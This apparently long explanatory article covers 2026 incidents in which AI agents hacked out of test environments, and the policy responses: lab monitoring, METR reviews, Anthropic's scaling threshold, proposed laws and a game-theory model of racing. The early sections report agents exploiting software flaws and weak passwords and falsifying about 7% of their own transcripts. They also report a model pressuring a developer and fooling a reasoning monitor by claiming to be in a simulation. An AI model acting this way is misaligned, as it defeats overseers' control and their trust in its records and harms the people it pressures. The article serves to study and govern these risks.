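OpenAI paused part of its training, isolated its test environments more strictly and required monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. When the most serious kind of alert goes off, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a sensible default, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. But half an hour is long for agents that sent 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of nearly 300 every half hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically.

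Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of the problem. It has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements for outside companies that run such tests. It found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also treated the model's claims about being in a simulation as true. The UK institute also began adding network controls and real-time monitoring to its own tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

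METR's outside investigation of the OpenAI incident was valuable but narrow. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid apart from free use of its models. They focused on the week of the attack and did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

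Agents had looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications, which complicates any investigation that relies on records. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access, initially for eight weeks, to investigate its four incidents.

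The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that 15 US state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it may have broken the law. The European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research.

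### Proving that software has no holes

Better monitoring helps people notice an escape, and formal verification can remove some of the flaws that make one possible. Engineers first write a specification, an exact statement of what must always be true of a program. For a program that looks up items in a list, the specification might require that it never read past the end of the list. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small checking program confirms every step.

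A proof can cover far more cases than testing can. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. But proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Language models are well suited to formally verifying software because, as in formal mathematics, the checker rejects any invalid proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected them to make verification far cheaper, so that people could afford to verify much more software. Kleppmann would also rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it.

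Such proofs cover only what their specifications state. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error when its input is below a set size wouldn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of flaw. People still have to decide which properties matter, so a specification can miss what they want, just as a reward can. Program size is also a limit. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines a lower-risk choice for verification and recommends also developing other defences that work for larger ones.

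Such proofs might have prevented only some of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in shared software, which verification might have removed if the specifications had covered that kind of flaw. Anthropic's models went through a connection that someone had left open and used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Perfect libraries would not have stopped them or protected the developer whom Mythos 5 pressured.

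*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would be reasonable to let AI build its own successors. Stronger cybersecurity was among the simplest suggestions. Conitzer thinks it would help if the successors were much more capable versions of today's AI that still acted mainly through computers, but would help less if they ran their own factories and robots, or if people could no longer understand their reasons.

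## Limits on capability growth, and the rivalry that works against them

Containment has to work on whatever AI a company builds next. Another way to protect people is to limit how fast capability grows, or to allow it to grow only once certain safeguards are in place. Either limit would give every other defence more time to work, but a company that accepts one may fall behind a company that doesn't.

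### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic last revised this threshold in July. The company would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress went through a "dramatic acceleration".

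An acceleration counts as dramatic if progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the normal rate. The normal rate is the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect now, whichever is higher. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration is likely.

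A company could double its researchers' productivity and still fall well short of this test. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three normal years of discoveries in one.

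The July revision also specified that the doubling test isn't met if the overall pace of progress is steady or falling, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This suits a test meant to detect the start of an explosion, but it also means AI could take over much of the research without triggering it. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply.

In August, Anthropic judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. This is a serious problem for a threshold based on the speed of progress, because a test on which scores have stopped rising cannot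 show whether progress has doubled.

METR questioned this judgement in November, when it found that the risk was low but that the threshold had plausibly been crossed. Both can be true, because the threshold is a warning about how fast capability may grow next, and a model can cross it without being able to do much harm itself.

Anthropic has since told investors, in the filing for its planned share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. But METR's main estimate was just under double the old pace, with a wide range around it. Measurements this imprecise can't show whether the company is above or below double, so the decision depends on who makes it and how cautious they want to be.

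METR's review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, gives some reason not to leave that to the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. One mistake it found was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

### What crossing the threshold would change

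Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in its original 2023 policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

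At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, test Claude's behaviour systematically, fund ambitious security projects, and publish reports that an outside reviewer has checked. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, but won't commit to meeting it on its own. Under that standard, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a state-backed team couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing a model, that no insider could, including the chief executive, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one.

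Its firm promises to delay depend on what competitors do.

| Situation once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with one has the risk contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
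| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last situation is the most worrying and may well be the most likely, since Anthropic and OpenAI often reach similar results within weeks of each other. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and most probably do.

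Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to treat thresholds as guidance. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or otherwise ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, the company will act as if it had crossed. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count. There is a good argument for this, since a company under pressure from rivals will find it easy to persuade itself that a crossing is harmless.

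Holding back a release doesn't slow this kind of growth much, because an unreleased model can still do a lot to help build its successor. Axios reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release a system it called Model 2, which appeared more powerful than its best public model. Anthropic's staff were nevertheless using Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data.

### Evaluators inside the companies

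Outsiders can check a company's judgement only if it lets them in, and the terms have varied a good deal.

| Check | What the evaluators could see | The company's control over what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August section on misaligned AI | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any of it |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and staff interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Could redact anything not public |
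| Six METR staff at Anthropic, announced in October | Access much like an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, announced in November | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic had a right of veto but redacted nothing, and that its comments didn't change their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem for readers, because if a company can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones will look good whatever the evaluators found, and outsiders can't tell how many were blocked.

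Redaction is a milder power, particularly when evaluators can disclose it. In the assessment of research speed, METR was free to say that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that they are missing most of the best evidence, but they can't weigh it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the missing information.

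Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares the six METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, and they are also there by agreement.

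Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The trustees who oversee the company can also ask for a review. But the rule gives Anthropic an awkward incentive to judge that a model is below the threshold, since that spares it the required review. To its credit, Anthropic has invited reviewers anyway. A company less interested in being checked could follow the same rule and avoid them.

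### Buying time by law

In June, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, quoted Anthropic as saying that effectively slowing development, to gain "more time to deal with its immense implications", would likely be good. SiliconANGLE mentions an open letter in which prominent AI researchers warned about recursive self-improvement. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September. These statements don't give anyone the power to make a company wait, and at the end of 2026 most of the legal measures that might do so were still proposals.

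| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September, not law |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement (US) | Outlaw AI that builds better AI | A stated priority of Representative Greg Casar for the next Congress |
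| AI Act (EU) | Lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers | Powers in force since 2 August |
| Manchester Compact (UK) | International principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use | Proposed on 30 November |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the superintelligence bill, and Casar set out the narrower priority in November, according to the magazine Reason. The Democrats' victory in that month's elections improved the chances of strong AI legislation, but the news site Transformer noted that any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

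Only the EU has powers it can already use. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers apply mainly to models on the market, and a company can use a model it hasn't sold to build the next one. The AI Act's disputed exemption for research might also cover much automated AI research.

The Manchester Compact is meant to address the international problem, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office said Britain would pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he wants nations to agree that people must always keep control. So far the compact is a list of subjects, with no capability limits or penalties. Britain also wants international principles to come before its own AI law, so it may be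 some time before either binds a company.

### Keeping people in the loop by design

Some researchers would rather change how AI improves than stop it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them, which they call co-improvement. People and AI would choose problems, design tests, invent methods, run experiments and interpret the results together, and each would get better by working with the other.

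Weston and Foerster acknowledge that much of this already happens. They want companies to pursue it deliberately, by measuring how well a model collaborates on research and training it to collaborate better, as companies did with coding. People at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the direction, but mostly because agents aren't good at choosing it yet.

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, expect co-improvement to be both faster and safer than full automation. It should be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things, and major advances have taken researchers much effort and many dead ends. It should be safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to notice that the system is solving the wrong problem. They point out that Silver and Sutton, who want agents to learn from their own experience, concede that such agents give people fewer opportunities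 to intervene. No experiment has compared the two approaches.

The claim about speed matters most because it determines whether co-improvement can survive competition. If people make research better, a company that removes them will fall behind, so nobody needs a rule to keep them. This was plausible in 2025 and probably still is, given how badly agents did at writing a conference paper on their own. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways. Once people become the slowest part of the process, a rival that drops them can move faster. Co-improvement therefore looks most stable now, and will probably need more protection as AI improves.

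People can also stay in the loop without having much influence. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges hesitate to overrule a fairly simple system on a familiar question, researchers will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's assessment that its successor is safe.

*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes requiring human decisions only at a few important points. A research model would act through a single non-AI gateway that records every action and can stop it. Routine work would run at full speed, but changes to the next model's training or tests would need written approval. A monitor from the same company would check every action, and a monitor from a different company would have to approve anything that wasn't routine. Any monitor could freeze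 the work, but only a person on an outside panel could restart it. People would also have to approve each successor model.

Having the system wait for people only where a mistake would be hard to undo takes much less time than involving them in everything. When Ginns and colleagues worked through five imagined incidents, their design stopped three before they took effect. That is a useful start, but the design didn't stop the other two in time, even though its designers had set up the tests themselves. A company facing a faster rival would also have little reason to accept outside control over restarting its research, so a government would probably have to require it.

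### Two players and one button

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. At a safety event in October, some participants disputed this. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer wrote down a simple game to find out when the description is accurate.

Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains a benefit of 1. Each process also causes an expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally, whoever started it. If the risks add up, two processes cause twice the damage. The payoffs to one player are then:

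| | Rival goes ahead | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Hold back | −r | 0 |

In both columns, going ahead instead of holding back changes the player's payoff by 1 − r, so a player who cares only about that payoff goes ahead whenever r is below 1, whatever the rival does. But if both go ahead, each gets 1 − 2r, which is negative when r is above ½. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when r is between ½ and 1.

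The risks from separate processes might not add together. Perhaps every process of this kind would end in disaster or none would, and nobody knows which. In that case a second process adds no danger, so two players who both go ahead get 1 − r each instead of 1 − 2r. This changes the decision for a player whose rival has already started, because that player faces the same danger either way and gains the benefit of 1 by joining in.

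| Do the risks add up? | r | Both go ahead | Go ahead alone | Hold back alone | Neither goes ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ¼ | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Both go ahead and are better off |
| Yes | ¾ | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Both go ahead and are worse off |
| Yes | 3/2 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Both hold back |
| No | 3/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Both go ahead, or both hold back |

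In the last row, each side does best by doing what its rival does, so both holding back and both going ahead are equilibria. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable, where one candle would be enough to burn the whole place down. Neither would light one if living there alone, but each may do so because the other already does. They could have reached this point gradually, by lighting tiny candles for years and continuing out of habit when only large ones were on sale. Conitzer suspects that AI companies are in a similar position, because everyone is used to everyone else pressing on.

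The real situation is probably between the two versions. Suppose a second process adds half as much damage as the first. At r = 3/2, starting alone still leaves a player 0.5 worse off, but joining a rival now leaves it 0.25 better off, so there are again two equilibria. Holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does only if r is above 2. Overlapping risks therefore make rivals' behaviour matter even when the danger is very large.

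### Which policy fits which case

If r is ¼ and the risks add up, a ban would leave each player 0.5 worse off. It makes more sense to go ahead and work on reducing the risk, with outside evaluators and people involved at the important steps.

At ¾, a promise to hold back won't last, because each player gains 0.25, or a quarter of the benefit, by breaking it. A penalty larger than that would make holding back the better choice. A company that expects self-improving AI to earn it many times its present revenue might treat a fine of 3% of turnover as a cost of doing business. Losing access to the European market would hurt much more. The penalty also has to apply to every serious competitor, and a national law covers only some of them.

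If r is 3/2 and the risks add up, the players don't need a treaty, because going ahead is bad even for the player who does it. They only need to know that r is that high. The best policy is then to provide good evidence, which is an argument for publishing more of what evaluators find. But people disagree enormously about r, and a company that sincerely believes it is ¼ will go ahead even if all the others are convinced it is 3/2.

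When r is 3/2 and the risks don't add together, each player mainly needs reassurance that the other will hold back. Let p be the chance that the rival goes ahead. Going ahead is worth −0.5 whatever the rival does, while holding back is worth −1.5 × p, so holding back is better when p is below a third. Inspections can therefore be imperfect, as long as they make each side reasonably confident that the other is holding back. The more dangerous the players think the technology is, the less confidence they need. At r = 3, holding back is better as long as p is below two thirds.

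More competitors make this harder. If a player has five rivals and each has an independent 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41%, which is too high when r is 3/2. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors suits this case quite well because it gives rivals a reason to be careful. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of its rivals, which it may seldom have.

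The game includes only the two players, but most of the people who would suffer the damage have no say in the decision and would get little of the benefit. A company that counts only its own losses will use a lower r than the public would, so two companies might both be happy to go ahead when doing so is terrible for everyone else. Governments therefore have a reason to act even when the companies see no dilemma.

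### Is the alarm self-serving?

Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it urged an industry-wide pause (Fortune, 2026). Warning that a product is enormously powerful can help sell it, and a pause would benefit whichever company was ahead when it began. Even the statement to investors that the research threshold may be close is weak evidence, because companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

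Conitzer doubts that a company would market its product by explaining how much damage it could do, and has the impression that many of the employees who raise concerns are sincere. But a company can have selfish motives and still be right, so the evidence matters more than the motive. The sceptics have a good point about the evidence, since Anthropic has kept so much of it private.

Sceptics can also accept the acceleration but doubt that it will matter so much. Anthropic wrote that for most people the pace of change would still depend on bottlenecks outside the laboratory, such as the decades it can take to learn a drug's long-term effects. But even if the wider economy changed slowly, oversight would be threatened if the systems inside a few companies became too capable for the people checking them. CFR, by contrast, criticises Anthropic for understating both the risks and how hard the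 technology will be to control.

### Defining and checking a ban

A ban on recursive self-improvement needs to define the term, and Conitzer's working group quickly found that its members meant different things by it. AI already does some of the steps in building the next model, and people do the rest. It isn't obvious whether the term still applies if people only supply the chips or only approve each step.

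Taken literally, a ban on AI that builds AI would cover some harmless activities. Conitzer, using an ordinary account, asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single instruction and then, when asked, looked for ways to improve the result. The new model was far less capable than the one that built it. Reason made a similar complaint about the broader Sanders bill, claiming in a headline that it would criminalise today's AI.

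Lawmakers could ban only AI that builds something better than itself, but then someone would have to predict how good a model will be before it exists. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to define. It would not affect ordinary users, because they can't get enough chips to train a very capable model. But lawmakers would have to tighten the limit regularly, because better methods let a company do more with the same chips.

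Checking compliance is at least as hard. Ginns and colleagues argue that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction joins it and someone can verify their compliance. They don't expect such an agreement, so they propose supervising self-improvement instead. METR's experience supports their doubts, because its staff had eleven weeks inside a cooperative company and still couldn't determine how much progress had sped up. Inspectors from a rival country would get much less help. A treaty would have to rely on something easier to check than the speed of research, such as whether a large data centre is running a training job.

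These objections weigh more heavily against a total ban than against limits in general. Speed limits are useful even though some drivers break them. But if one undetected project can do all the damage, a treaty that stops nine projects out of ten may achieve little beyond a delay, and the value of that delay depends on how people use it.

### When slowing down together looks like a cartel

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers lose when companies stop competing. An agreement among AI companies to slow down could look much the same, whatever its purpose. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers saw public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders as evidence of an illegal agreement.

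Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work needn't wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Their caution is reasonable, because an exemption for "safety" could also protect an agreement to keep prices high or smaller competitors out, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference when so much of the evidence is confidential. Companies can avoid much of the problem by sharing test results and methods without agreeing on when to train or release anything. That could help them agree on how large r is, but it does little about a prisoner's dilemma, where each company needs to know that the others are bound too. A law that sets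 the same limit for every company would bind them all without an agreement among competitors.
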